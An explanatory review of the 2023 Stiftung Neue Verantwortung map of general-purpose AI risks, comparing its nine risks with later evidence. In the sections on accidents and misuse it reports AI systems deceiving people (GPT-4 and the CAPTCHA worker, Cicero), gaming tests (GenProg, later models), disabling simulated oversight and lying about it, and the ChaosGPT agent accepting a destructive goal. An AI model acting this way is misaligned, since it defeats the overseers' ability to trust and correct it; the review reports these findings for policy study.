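# The Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's 2023 Map of General-Purpose AI Risks

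## What is the SNV map, and why did it appear in July 2023?

*Governing General Purpose AI* (2023), by Pegah Maham and Sabrina Küspert, is a 47-page policy brief on the risks of general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. Its core is the map named in its subtitle, *A Comprehensive Map of Unreliability, Misuse and Systemic Risks*, which sorts nine risks into three categories and illustrates them with incidents, experiments and imagined scenarios. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), a non-profit think tank in Berlin that works on technology and society and is now called interface, published the brief on 20 July 2023. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, one of the world's first legal frameworks on AI, and Maham and Küspert wrote for the officials and politicians involved, both in the EU institutions and in member state governments.

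Maham directed SNV's programme on artificial intelligence and data science and was particularly interested in measuring and forecasting AI progress. Küspert was a fellow at SNV while also spending time at the University of Oxford. She had earlier helped to set up the "Responsible AI" practice at the Boston Consulting Group and, with two co-authors, had written a report on the value chain of general-purpose AI for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The brief relies on that report for its account of who controls access to the models. The publisher's website now lists both Maham and Küspert as former team members. Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, supported the programme that produced the brief. SNV's overall funding came from foundations, public funds and corporate donations, and it described its experts as independent of lobby groups and political parties.

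The map sorts risks by their source. Unreliability risks are unintended harms that arise because developers cannot fully predict or control what a model does. Misuse risks come from people who use a model with malicious intent. Systemic risks, as the brief uses the term, come from the concentration of AI development in a few companies and from how quickly everyone else adopts the technology.

| Risks from unreliability | Misuse risks | Systemic risks |
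|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and stereotype reproduction | Cyber crime | Economic power centralisation and inequality |
| Misinformation and privacy violations | Biosecurity threats | Ideological homogenisation from value embedding |
| Accidents | Politically motivated misuse | Disruptions from outpaced societal adaptation |

The map separates unreliability from misuse and systemic risks because making models reliable would remove only the first kind of risk. Fraudsters could still use a model that followed instructions perfectly, and a handful of firms would still own such models. Maham and Küspert concede that the categories overlap and call the map a starting point.

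### The models in question

Maham and Küspert define a general-purpose AI model as an AI model designed for generality of output, with a wide range of possible applications. Their example is GPT-4, the model underlying ChatGPT, a product run by the model's developer, OpenAI. Other companies have also built on GPT-4. Duolingo uses it for language lessons, Be My Eyes for describing the surroundings to blind people, and GitHub for a programming assistant. These are downstream applications, meaning products built on another company's model. If a legal rule applies only to the finished product, Duolingo has to comply with it for its own product, even though OpenAI made the decisions about the model's training data and design.

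Maham and Küspert write of "potentially thousands" of such applications, but the evidence for that number is thin. They extrapolated from one online market map, which listed just over 800 in July 2023, up from 300 in January. They have better evidence for the contrast between few developers and many users. ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, while the leading models came from Meta, Microsoft with its partner OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and very few others.

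The vocabulary was unsettled in 2023. "Foundation model" emphasizes that others build on the model, while "generative AI" covers both models and applications that produce content. The choice of term could have legal consequences. *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), written for the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, warned against a law that put heavier duties on foundation models than on other general-purpose systems. Providers might then bar European businesses from building on their systems to avoid the stricter class. The paper's own classification shows how hard the line was to draw. It did not count Anthropic's Claude as a foundation model, on the grounds that Anthropic offered it only as a stand-alone product, but in the same month Maham and Küspert named a legal-services company, Robin AI, that was already using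 Claude in its business.

### Five traits that make the models hard to govern

Maham and Küspert name five characteristics that set these models apart from other AI, and much of the map depends on them.

The first problem is opacity. The models are neural networks, made up of many layers of interconnected calculations whose settings are determined by training on data. A person can follow the branches of a regression tree, a simpler statistical model, to see why it gave a certain answer, but nobody, including the developers, can reliably do this with a large neural network. Testing does not solve the problem, because the possible inputs are practically unlimited and good behaviour on some of them is weak evidence about the rest.

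It is also hard to find out what a model can do. Further training on specialised data ("fine-tuning") had markedly improved models' results in mathematics and in answering medical questions. Simply asking a model to reason step by step could enable it to solve problems it had previously failed. Access to a browser, a database or a programming environment further extended what models could do. Tests on the day of a model's release may therefore reveal only part of what users will get out of it a year later.

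The third trait, growing agency, was still emerging in July 2023. Maham and Küspert use "agency" to mean longer-term planning, fewer instructions on how to reach a goal, and less human oversight of the steps in between. They point to Cicero, a Meta system that played the negotiation game Diplomacy at a human level, and to AutoGPT, an open-source program that gives GPT-4 memory and outside tools so that it can make, revise and carry out plans. They call AutoGPT "significantly limited", but they worry about what happens when people give such systems high-stakes work and stop checking it.

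A company that builds on a general-purpose model also inherits the model's structure and its flaws, which the company can neither see properly nor repair. One flaw can therefore turn up in thousands of products. Maham and Küspert take this point largely from a policy brief that the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the big technology companies, released with outside researchers and more than 50 signatories. The brief states that such risks "cannot be effectively mitigated at the application layer". Of the five traits, inheritance has the most direct legal consequence. If the brief is right, downstream companies cannot carry out duties placed only on them, and the law has to cover the model's developer.

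The last trait is a pace of progress that surprises even experts. The brief says professional forecasters predicted in 2021 that AI would score 13% on a dataset of mathematics problems by mid-2022, and the result was 50%. The footnote cites a 2021 blog post, which predates the result, but Steinhardt (2022), the Berkeley researcher who commissioned the forecasts, confirms both figures in *AI forecasting one year in*. His group had built the dataset, MATH, from competition problems. The best system scored 6.9% when the forecasting contest opened. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind, competing for prize money, expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%.

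The example is good, though less clear-cut than the brief makes it look. The 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due and raised the record from about 7%, so a one-day delay would have made the forecasters look too optimistic. The same contest included a test of how robust image classifiers are to deliberately altered pictures, and progress there was somewhat slower than forecast. Citing both results would have supported the brief's case better than the single number did, because together they show ability improving faster than expected and dependability improving more slowly. Later progress on MATH was also less surprising. By 30 June 2023, three weeks before the brief appeared, the record stood at 69.6%, which Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, found well within his own expectations and those of the forecasting site Metaculus.

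Forecasters mostly continued to underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that the general public, AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with the best records in predicting world events) had all expected too little. Only the heads of AI companies had mostly expected too much, and only slightly. Todd's own forecast was that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a much harder mathematics test, by the end of 2026; it reached 94% by September. The same evidence shows that AI systems now have agency, a trait they were previously only moving towards. Most forecasters expected AI to manage three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

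So the claim about surprise has held up well for abilities. Maham and Küspert also conclude from it that the models' impact and risks are hard to predict, and on this Todd's record is more mixed. Company revenues grew faster than forecast, but most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by that point. Economies seem to change more slowly than benchmark scores, which can jump in a day, so policymakers seem to have slightly more time than the mathematics scores suggest.

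### A law in mid-negotiation

The AI Act's timetable explains the date of the brief. The European Commission presented its draft on 21 April 2021, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022 (Pingen, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2023). The Commission's draft concentrated on AI systems with an intended purpose, such as sorting job applications, so it had no obvious place for a general-purpose model that can also write poems and debug software.

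The Council and the European Parliament both wanted to fill this gap with direct rules. The Council proposed rules for general-purpose AI in its position of December 2022. The Parliament followed in June 2023 with duties for providers of what it called foundation models. Providers would have to show that they had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. They would also have to involve independent experts in evaluating their models. The Parliament also wanted an AI Office to monitor the models and report on them every year.

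The Council's text put general-purpose systems in a single class, while the Parliament's treated foundation models separately and set more detailed duties. Brakel and Uuk preferred the Council's classification but the Parliament's duties. The Council's text also included a conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the rules. Providers would have carried it out themselves, but Brakel and Uuk wanted an outside body to do it. Until shortly before, there had been dispute over whether the Act should cover general-purpose AI at all. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, a statement for a hearing in the German parliament on 24 May, Muller (2023) described proposals ranging from leaving general-purpose AI out of the Act to giving it a status of its own.

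In July, the three institutions were entering the closing negotiations (the "trilogue") with broad support for direct rules but no agreed text. Maham and Küspert called the coming months crucial, and a map of risks could still influence what the rules covered. They also had reason to look beyond the EU, since a European law might shape models everywhere through the "Brussels effect", the tendency of EU rules to spread to other jurisdictions. Britain had just announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, and the G7 governments had begun their own discussions. The EU adopted the final Act in 2024, including duties for providers of general-purpose models. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) traces these duties along the value chain.

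SNV joined the debate before the brief came out, when Maham held a public online discussion on 27 April 2023 with Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who heads FLI. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Is halting AI development the right aim for Europe’s AI policy?* contains the announcement and transcript. FLI had recently published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Members of the European Parliament working on the AI Act had replied in their own letter that they found the call needlessly alarmist but agreed that the subject needed serious political attention. During the discussion, Maham also read out leaked plans for the Parliament's rules on foundation models.

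Tegmark wanted AI companies to pass an outside safety check before release, as vaccine makers must. He also wanted governments to monitor computing power, which is harder to hide than data and less intrusive to regulate than people. Maham pressed him on the prospect of humanity losing control of its machines, which she said had no precedent. He agreed that nobody could be certain, but argued that the uncertainty was itself a reason to act. Three months later, the brief included both of his main fears, with loss of control at the far end of "accidents" and monopoly among the systemic risks. Its recommendations do not include the call for a pause.

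### How the authors compiled it

The brief synthesizes existing literature. Maham and Küspert ran no experiments, interviews or surveys for it, apart from a question about rent caps that Maham had put to ChatGPT and posted on Twitter. Its 240 footnotes cite academic papers, newspaper reports, consultancy studies, publications by Europol and the German cyber-security authority, some tweets, and documents from the AI companies, including OpenAI's promotional pages about its customers. A tweet is the only source for a striking example of expert surprise, a passage in an Oxford professor's history of AI from early 2021 that classed writing interesting stories as "nowhere near solved".

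The reading behind the paper is narrower than the number of footnotes suggests, because many of them cite the same few works, above all a long Stanford-led report on foundation models, a taxonomy of language-model risks by DeepMind researchers, and the AI Now brief. Relying on earlier surveys is normal for a policy paper and probably made the map sounder. But Maham and Küspert do not explain how they searched, why they settled on nine risks, or what they considered and left out, so readers cannot check their judgement that the map is "comprehensive", as the subtitle puts it. They write that policymakers should weigh the risks and set priorities among them, but they do not rank the nine risks themselves or assign a probability or severity to any of them.

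## Which harms does it trace to unreliable models and to misuse?

Maham and Küspert often mix incidents, experiments and imagined scenarios within one paragraph when arguing for the first six risks. False legal research in a real court case deserves more weight than an imagined power cut, so the table separates their main examples.

| Risk | Observed incidents | Experiments | Imagined scenarios |
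|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Twitch bans an AI-generated show over transphobic jokes | An image generator depicts doctors and judges | A biased model disadvantages job applicants |
| Misinformation and privacy | A lawyer relies on false research from ChatGPT | A model answers less accurately when users seem less educated | A patient receives a wrong diagnosis |
| Accidents | Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatens users | GPT-4 deceives an online worker | A power grid or financial market fails |
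| Cyber crime | Fraudsters clone relatives' voices | Language models write phishing emails | Unusual phishing attacks arrive in a sudden flood |
| Biosecurity | None | A drug-discovery model designs toxic molecules | Laypeople get help with biological weapons |
| Political misuse | A fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon moves share prices | GPT-3 persuades about as well as people do | A state monitors its population in real time |

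Biosecurity is the only one of the six risks not supported by an incident. The incident under accidents is mild, involving threatening messages but no physical damage.

Several of these claims have better evidence three years later. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews research published before December 2025, with guidance from more than 100 experts. It focuses on risks at the frontier of AI ability and drops bias and privacy as topics, so it is less useful for checking the brief's claims about those two.

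### Discrimination and stereotypes

General-purpose models learn from internet data that contains society's prejudices, and they are likely to repeat those prejudices without countermeasures. Maham and Küspert think a model's bias could reach further than that of any person or group, because it could affect people in every product that relies on the model, while a prejudiced recruiter affects only the people who apply to one company.

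The paper's best evidence is a Bloomberg experiment on Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator. Bloomberg compared the model's pictures of various occupations with US employment figures. Women make up 39% of American doctors, but only 7% of the pictures of doctors seemed to show women. For judges, the figures were 34% and 3%. The model therefore exaggerated an existing imbalance, understating women's share more than fivefold for doctors and elevenfold for judges.

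The experiment does not show where the distortion arose, because pictures of doctors on the internet may already show too few women. It also concerns pictures, while the more serious worry is about decisions. On decisions, the brief offers only a hypothetical model that associates professional qualifications with certain ethnic groups, and a German broadcaster's investigation of recruitment software that reacted to the background of an applicant's video. That software was arbitrary, which is a different fault from repeating society's prejudices.

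Bengio and colleagues add a little support for the proposed mechanism. They found that models still performed worse in languages that are rare in their training data, and they list biased medical information among the documented failures. Neither finding shows how many people have missed out on a job or a correct diagnosis because of a biased model.

### Misinformation and private data

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact. Galactica, a model that Meta built to support scientific work, made up facts, formulas and articles that "sounded right and authoritative", and Meta took the public demo down after three days. Maham and Küspert add that people check a model's answers less as its abilities grow, so a better model can do more harm when it is wrong.

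One example of misplaced trust is a New York lawyer who used false legal research from ChatGPT and said in his defence that the chatbot's apparent competence had led him to believe it. The brief describes him as "facing charges", which sounds like a prosecution, but the newspaper report it cites was about court sanctions. In two other incidents, ChatGPT damaged people's reputations by wrongly naming an Australian mayor as a guilty party in a bribery scandal and by accusing a law professor of sexual harassment in an incident that never happened.

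In the gravest case, a Belgian man reportedly took his own life after six weeks of intensive conversation with a chatbot. The order of events does not establish what the chatbot contributed. Bengio and colleagues mention further deaths after long exchanges with chatbots and note that investigations were still under way.

Later research found that fabricated answers had become less common by the end of 2025, but that leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates. These models could pass medical exams, yet in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. This supports the brief's concern about trust, because a model's exam results give patients and doctors good reason to believe its other answers.

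Privacy violations differ in that the harmful output is true. A model can memorise personal details from its training data and later reproduce them. The people concerned may never have published these details, which can come from a data leak or somebody else's post. Developers cannot easily undo this because they cannot search a trained neural network for a name and delete it. As evidence, Maham and Küspert quote the AI Now Institute on models that reproduce phone numbers, addresses and medical documents. The research behind that quotation concerned diffusion models, which typically generate images, so it is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

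Bengio and colleagues describe a newer kind of leak, in which an AI agent exposed a user's private image by sending it to an outside tool. Cleaning the training data would not have prevented this, because the user had supplied the image.

### Accidents

An unreliable model can cause an accident once somebody connects it to a machine, a power grid or a market. Maham and Küspert imagine a factory robot that fails to recognise the workers around it. They expect competition to make such accidents likelier, because a company or state may accept occasional failures from a model that usually outperforms the alternative. They admit that they had to extrapolate, since nobody had yet used general-purpose models in critical large-scale settings. As a real incident, they cite the Bing chatbot telling one user, "I will not harm you unless you harm me first".

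The map traces accidents to three technical causes, the first of which is unusual input. Certain odd strings of characters made ChatGPT give bizarre answers to questions it normally handled well, and barely noticeable changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it. No test can cover every input, so some of these failures will only be discovered in use.

The second cause is a badly specified goal. In a hypothetical case, engineers reward a medical dosing system for achieving the right concentration of a drug at the moment of measurement. The system could learn to give a surge just before each measurement and neglect the level in between. The brief's real example is GenProg, a program that repairs faulty code. GenProg scored higher the closer its output came to sample solutions, and it got a perfect score by deleting the sample files and producing no output.

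The brief mistakenly presents GenProg as an error of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The sources in its footnotes describe GenProg as evolutionary software, which produces many variants of a program, keeps those that score best and varies them again. The anecdote still shows that a system may exploit a poorly chosen score, but it is not evidence about reinforcement learning, and GenProg was not a general-purpose model. Bengio and colleagues have since provided better evidence. They report that general-purpose models increasingly find loopholes in developers' tests, scoring well without doing what the tests were meant to measure.

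The third cause is the most speculative. Money, influence and control over one's surroundings are useful for almost any goal, so a capable agent might pursue them even if nobody asked it to. Maham and Küspert call these "instrumental goals" and acknowledge that the evidence came only from early experiments. In one evaluation, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired so that an online worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy-playing system, told another player "i am on the phone with my gf" to explain a technical outage. Both statements were deceptive, but neither model was seeking power.

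Later experiments produced behaviour closer to the risks the brief described. Bengio and colleagues report that some models, when told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so, although the instruction was extreme and the setting artificial. Models also increasingly recognised when they were being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Bengio and colleagues concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not yet escape human control, and they found experts divided on whether future ones would.

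That reassurance rested partly on agents losing track of long tasks, and that part quickly became outdated. In 2025, agents could complete software tasks of only 20 to 30 minutes with 80% reliability, compared with the three hours that Todd reported for April 2026. Longer tasks give a misdirected agent more time to act before a person checks on it, though they do not make an agent seek power.

### Misuse and cyber crime

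Maham and Küspert call general-purpose models "dual-use", meaning that people can use them for good or bad ends without changing the technology. Criminals can use an openly available model, steal one, or get around the safeguards of a commercial one, so they do not need to build their own. Developers have since improved those safeguards, but Bengio and colleagues found that users could still sometimes bypass them, and that safeguards are easier to remove from models that anyone can download.

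The brief's most dramatic example is ChaosGPT, a version of the AutoGPT agent that a user told to "destroy humanity". It looked up nuclear weapons, posted tweets in search of supporters and tried to recruit another AI agent. It got no further, and Maham and Küspert say the system was not capable of the task, so the example shows only that an agent may accept a malicious goal.

The map divides cyber crime into fraud that uses computers and attacks on the computers themselves. General-purpose models make it easier for fraudsters to write convincing messages and to build the fake sites, such as banking websites, where they often send victims. The models can also imitate the style of a particular person or organisation. By spring 2023, American newspapers were reporting on scammers who had apparently cloned the voices of their victims' relatives.

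This prediction has held up well. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who transferred millions to impostors and a study in which listeners took cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. They could not say how common such fraud is, because few victims report it and nobody systematically collects the figures.

The brief's chapter on misuse overlooks a documented harm, the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. The victims are overwhelmingly women and girls. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said somebody had done this to them. The motive is often neither fraud nor politics, so the harm has no obvious place among the map's three misuse risks.

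Maham and Küspert were more cautious about cyberattacks. Criminals had already used ChatGPT to help write malicious software, but such software was cheap and plentiful anyway, so they called the likely impact unclear. That had begun to change by November 2025. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's report that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work of an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions.

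Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026, so dangerous that it gave the model only to selected organisations to secure their own software. Epoch AI checked this concern against the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploitation, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack.

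Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In April, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws at 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level, and in May it was 262% above. But the organisations had received up to $100 million in credits to look for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with that much money. In curl, a heavily checked program, Mythos found one low-severity flaw.

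*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, also showed a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems.

Models can now clearly do much of an attacker's work, which was uncertain in 2023. It is still unclear whether attackers gain more from this than defenders, who can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. Epoch AI expected that wide access to models like Mythos would force software makers to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big rise in successful attacks.

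### Biosecurity

Maham and Küspert argue that most people don't attempt to make biological weapons because they lack expertise that once took years of training, and that a model could lower this barrier by explaining difficult material clearly or helping with the work. They support this mainly with research done for other purposes.

The paper's most striking example is an AI model that, within hours, generated known chemical warfare agents and new molecules that it predicted would be even more toxic. This example fits the argument poorly. The model was specialised for drug discovery, so the result is weak evidence about general-purpose models, and it concerns chemistry although it appears under the heading of biology. Predicted toxicity also can't be confirmed until somebody makes the substance. An agent built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that could plan and carry out scientific experiments is more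 relevant evidence, as is OpenAI's own warning that GPT-4 could gather hard-to-find public information and make it understandable to non-experts.

The case that AI models could help people develop biological weapons was much stronger by 2026. Bengio and colleagues report that several leading developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. In one study, a model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures.

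Knowing the answer to a laboratory question is still different from doing the work. The best evidence on this comes from studies that compare people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Earlier studies found little or no benefit from the model, but they were small and soon out of date. A more recent one found a substantial benefit on harmless substitute tasks. Researchers can hardly test the dangerous tasks themselves, for legal and ethical reasons, and some experts argue that obtaining equipment and materials remains a serious obstacle. The brief's mechanism therefore looks more plausible than it did in 2023, but the size of the danger remains unknown.

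### Disinformation and surveillance

Maham and Küspert expected general-purpose models to let many more groups afford disinformation campaigns, which used to need many writers. Their example of an earlier campaign is the Russian "troll factory" that targeted the 2016 US election and spent more than a million dollars a month. They also expected the models to make campaigns more effective through one-to-one conversations adapted to each person. In early experiments, GPT-3 had persuaded people on political topics about as well as human writers did. The brief also cites a study in which conversations with a chatbot improved people's attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, which shows that the same technique can spread accurate information too.

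AI has since become more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments in which AI models and human persuaders talked with 6,923 people. On British policy questions, the models shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours each. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI model raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

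In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven leading models in two survey experiments and found them more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

The brief was less accurate about why AI is persuasive. It stressed personalisation and human-like traits such as empathy, but Hackenburg and colleagues found that the quantity of information mattered most. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, people found it more human-like, but it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching.

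Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people's sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false. This is probably the most troubling result for anyone worried about disinformation.

A campaign's influence, however, also depends on how long the effect lasts and how many people it can reach. Five to ten months later, the AI models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also paid volunteers who talked for a median of 14 minutes, and few campaigns could get that much time from the public. Bengio and colleagues found little sign that AI-driven manipulation was already widespread. Only about 1% of the social media content flagged as misleading was classified as AI-generated. Getting a message in front of people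 often costs more than writing it, and cheaper text does little to reduce that cost. The brief was right about persuasive ability but gave too little weight to the cost of finding an audience.

The brief's argument about surveillance also rests on the cost of labour. Reading millions of messages requires either many people or software that struggles with irony, context and foreign languages. Maham and Küspert cite experiments in which general-purpose models analysed nuanced text, including implicit hate speech, about as well as human readers. A government could use the same ability to identify dissent. The inference is reasonable, but the brief names no government that had used a general-purpose model this way, so the risk was still hypothetical in 2023.

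## Which risks does it call systemic, and do the three categories hold apart?

The map's remaining three risks stem from concentrated development and rapid adoption, and can arise without a faulty model or a criminal. Maham and Küspert thought the models might become a new layer of digital infrastructure on which public and private services would depend. Morgan Stanley was already using GPT-4 in wealth management, and the payments company Stripe was using it to help detect fraud.

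### Economic power and inequality

Training a leading model takes more computing power, data and expertise than most organisations have. The companies that can train one decide how others reach it. If they offer it through an API, an online connection to a model that stays on the developer's machines, they can choose and monitor their customers, set the price and decide whether anyone may adapt the model. They give up much of this control if they publish the model for download. But Maham and Küspert point out that the developer still decides how much to reveal about the training data, and that running a model for many customers takes computing power, often from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Google and Microsoft are also among the few companies behind the leading models, so a start-up that avoids their models may still rent their servers.

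The second part of the argument is that if models can do the work of employees at many skill levels, money that used to go to wages will go to the owners of the models and applications. The brief cites a McKinsey estimate that generative AI could add more than a trillion dollars a year in business value, and acknowledges that experts disagree about how many jobs are at risk.

Inequality and concentrated economic power need not occur together. Maham and Küspert expect the gains to go mostly to "the few developers" of the models and "the many providers" of applications. If many providers share the gains, workers may still lose out to owners, but economic power isn't necessarily concentrated. A government might tackle inequality with taxes and concentration with competition law, so it matters which problem is larger. The brief also describes development as relatively centralised in the United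 States and names no Chinese developer, so it is a poor guide to how concentrated the world market was.

Inequality could also grow between users and between countries. A survey found that Americans with higher incomes and more education were more likely to be familiar with ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that they benefit more from it. The argument about countries is stronger. Poorer economies tend to have less capital and rely on labour-intensive industries, so a technology that raises the return on capital would favour richer ones. It might also reverse some of the progress developing countries have made.

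Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, but probably fewer than 10% of people do across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. This supports the brief's expectation of unequal access, but does not yet show that incomes are diverging as a result.

### Values built into the models

After its main training, a language model reflects the values in its data. Developers then train it further to prevent biased or offensive output. They may have people judge its answers by the company's guidelines, or have another AI model judge them by a written list of principles, a method Anthropic calls "Constitutional AI". Maham and Küspert call this further training value embedding. It shifts influence from everyone who wrote the training text to the few people who write the guidelines.

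The remedy for one risk on the map therefore adds to another. Developers embed values partly to reduce discrimination, but no set of values is neutral. In an example from an OpenAI paper, somebody has to decide whether a model should oppose presenting alternative medicine as a scientific substitute for medical treatment. The better the training works, the more closely the model's answers to hundreds of millions of users will reflect that decision. Maham and Küspert fear that this could narrow the range of opinion, and that a model's values could stay fixed while society's views change.

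They offer two pieces of evidence. Researchers gave ChatGPT the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, and in repeated trials its answers came closest to the Greens. In Maham's own experiment, ChatGPT listed arguments against rent caps when asked why they are bad, but gave arguments on both sides when asked why they are good.

Both results suggest a political leaning, but neither shows where it came from. The argument about developers' power depends on the leaning coming from the guidelines, but it could also have come from the training data. A single pair of prompts is also weak evidence, since a model may answer differently when someone repeats or rewords the question. The leaning does not seem to be unique to ChatGPT. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a scholarly article that cites the brief on systemic risks, mentions a study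 of 14 language models in which many popular systems gave biased answers to sensitive political questions.

Opinion would become more uniform only if the models leaned the same way and people followed them. The persuasive effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured had mostly faded months later. A model that someone consults every day might have a more lasting influence, which an experiment with short conversations cannot measure.

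One possible solution is to let users choose a model's values, which OpenAI had announced plans to do within limits "defined by society". Maham and Küspert object that people would then hear mostly what they already believe. They cite research that found models repeating users' political views back to them, a tendency called sycophancy.

The 2023 map describes the echo chambers that customised values could create as homogenisation at the level of the individual, which is a loose use of the word. Each person would meet less disagreement, but society as a whole could become more divided. The category therefore covers two nearly opposite outcomes, and neither uniform nor customised values would let a developer avoid it. The map's point about procedure is more useful, because outsiders cannot debate a company's guidelines if the company keeps them secret. Publishing them would make a debate possible,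 though the company would still make the final decision.

### Adoption that outpaces society

The ninth risk is the speed at which general-purpose AI is spreading. Some experts compare the technology to the steam engine or electricity, which brought large benefits along with disruption. Maham and Küspert worried that it was spreading too fast for governments to retrain workers or build safety nets in time. They also expected it to reach skilled office work and creative jobs, which earlier automation had largely spared. Artists also faced models that could imitate their style while the law on copyright and training data remained unclear.

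In education, some institutions quickly banned ChatGPT because they feared plagiarism and a loss of critical thinking, while the European University Association preferred to adapt teaching to the technology. The brief includes the worries that students will rely too much on AI and that they will learn too little about it to succeed in the job market. A school can therefore fail its students by adopting AI too quickly or too slowly, and a general call to slow down would not help it decide how quickly to adopt it.

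The discussion of mental health focuses on attachment to AI companions. People had formed close and even romantic relationships with them, and some were heartbroken when a software update changed their companion. Maham and Küspert expected such dependence to grow as models became more human-like. They also thought personalised content could make online games more addictive.

The premise about speed has held up. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they did the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems each week. The predicted disruption is harder to confirm. Todd's review of forecasts found no large effect on employment so far, and investigators were still examining the deaths that followed long exchanges with chatbots. The brief also gives no measure of how fast society can adapt, so it is unclear what evidence would show that AI had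 outpaced society.

### Where the categories overlap

The three categories rest on the reasoning that neither making models reliable nor ending misuse would remove the systemic risks. This is a good argument against relying on a single remedy, but it is less useful for classifying incidents, because one event can have several causes.

The death of the Belgian chatbot user appears in the brief twice, under misinformation and under mental health. Both placements make sense. The model was unreliable if it gave harmful answers that its developers did not intend, and the death also belongs with the effects of rapid adoption if the man had come to depend on the chatbot emotionally. These problems call for different measures, since a model that passed every test of how it responds to people in distress might still encourage dependence. The case had little to do with the dominance of big technology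 companies, because the chatbot ran on an open-source model from EleutherAI, one of the smaller developers.

Maham and Küspert call the categories "not fully separable". For example, they say that a model nobody checks for truthfulness can help people spread disinformation, and that biased training data can deepen economic inequality. They describe the map as a starting point, which is a fair defence of the overlap, because a policymaker can use a list of risks even if some incidents belong in two categories.

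This defence does not cover a weakness in the systemic category. Concentrated ownership and rapid adoption have little in common except that neither is a malfunction or a misuse. They don't always occur together, since a monopolist might slow adoption by charging high prices. Lost jobs appear under both economic inequality and societal disruption. Maham and Küspert themselves say that rapid adoption makes most other risks worse, so it is as much an aggravating condition as a separate risk.

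A more serious problem for policymakers is that reducing one risk can increase another. Publishing models for download reduces the power of a few companies, but according to the brief it also makes misuse difficult to address. Strict access controls would have the reverse effect. A government would need some idea of how likely and severe each harm is before it could choose. The brief gives no such estimates, and its map shows the risks side by side without showing how they conflict.

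### Other ways to sort the risks

Ten months after the brief, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio 2024) divided the risks into almost the same three categories: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. An international group of experts wrote this interim report, which governments had commissioned at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The full report of 2025 kept the division (Global Relay, *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*), and so did the 2026 edition.

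The resemblance suggests that the division seemed natural to other people working on the same problem. It is not evidence that the experts borrowed from the brief. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had already separated dangers that people create on purpose from those they create by mistake in a 2016 classification. Interface, formerly SNV, appears among the reviewers of the 2026 edition, but that shows only that the think tank took part in the later process.

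Writers on these risks have not always agreed on how to categorize them. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) went further than the Stiftung's map and called all 13 of its categories systemic. It followed the AI Act, which uses the term for the scale of a harm, not its source.

| Harm | Maham and Küspert | Bengio (interim report) | Category in Uuk and colleagues |
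|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Unreliability | Malfunction | Discrimination |
| Loss of control | Unreliability | Malfunction | Control |
| Privacy violations | Unreliability | Systemic | No separate category |
| Biological weapons | Misuse | Malicious use | Warfare |
| Job losses | Systemic | Systemic | Economy |
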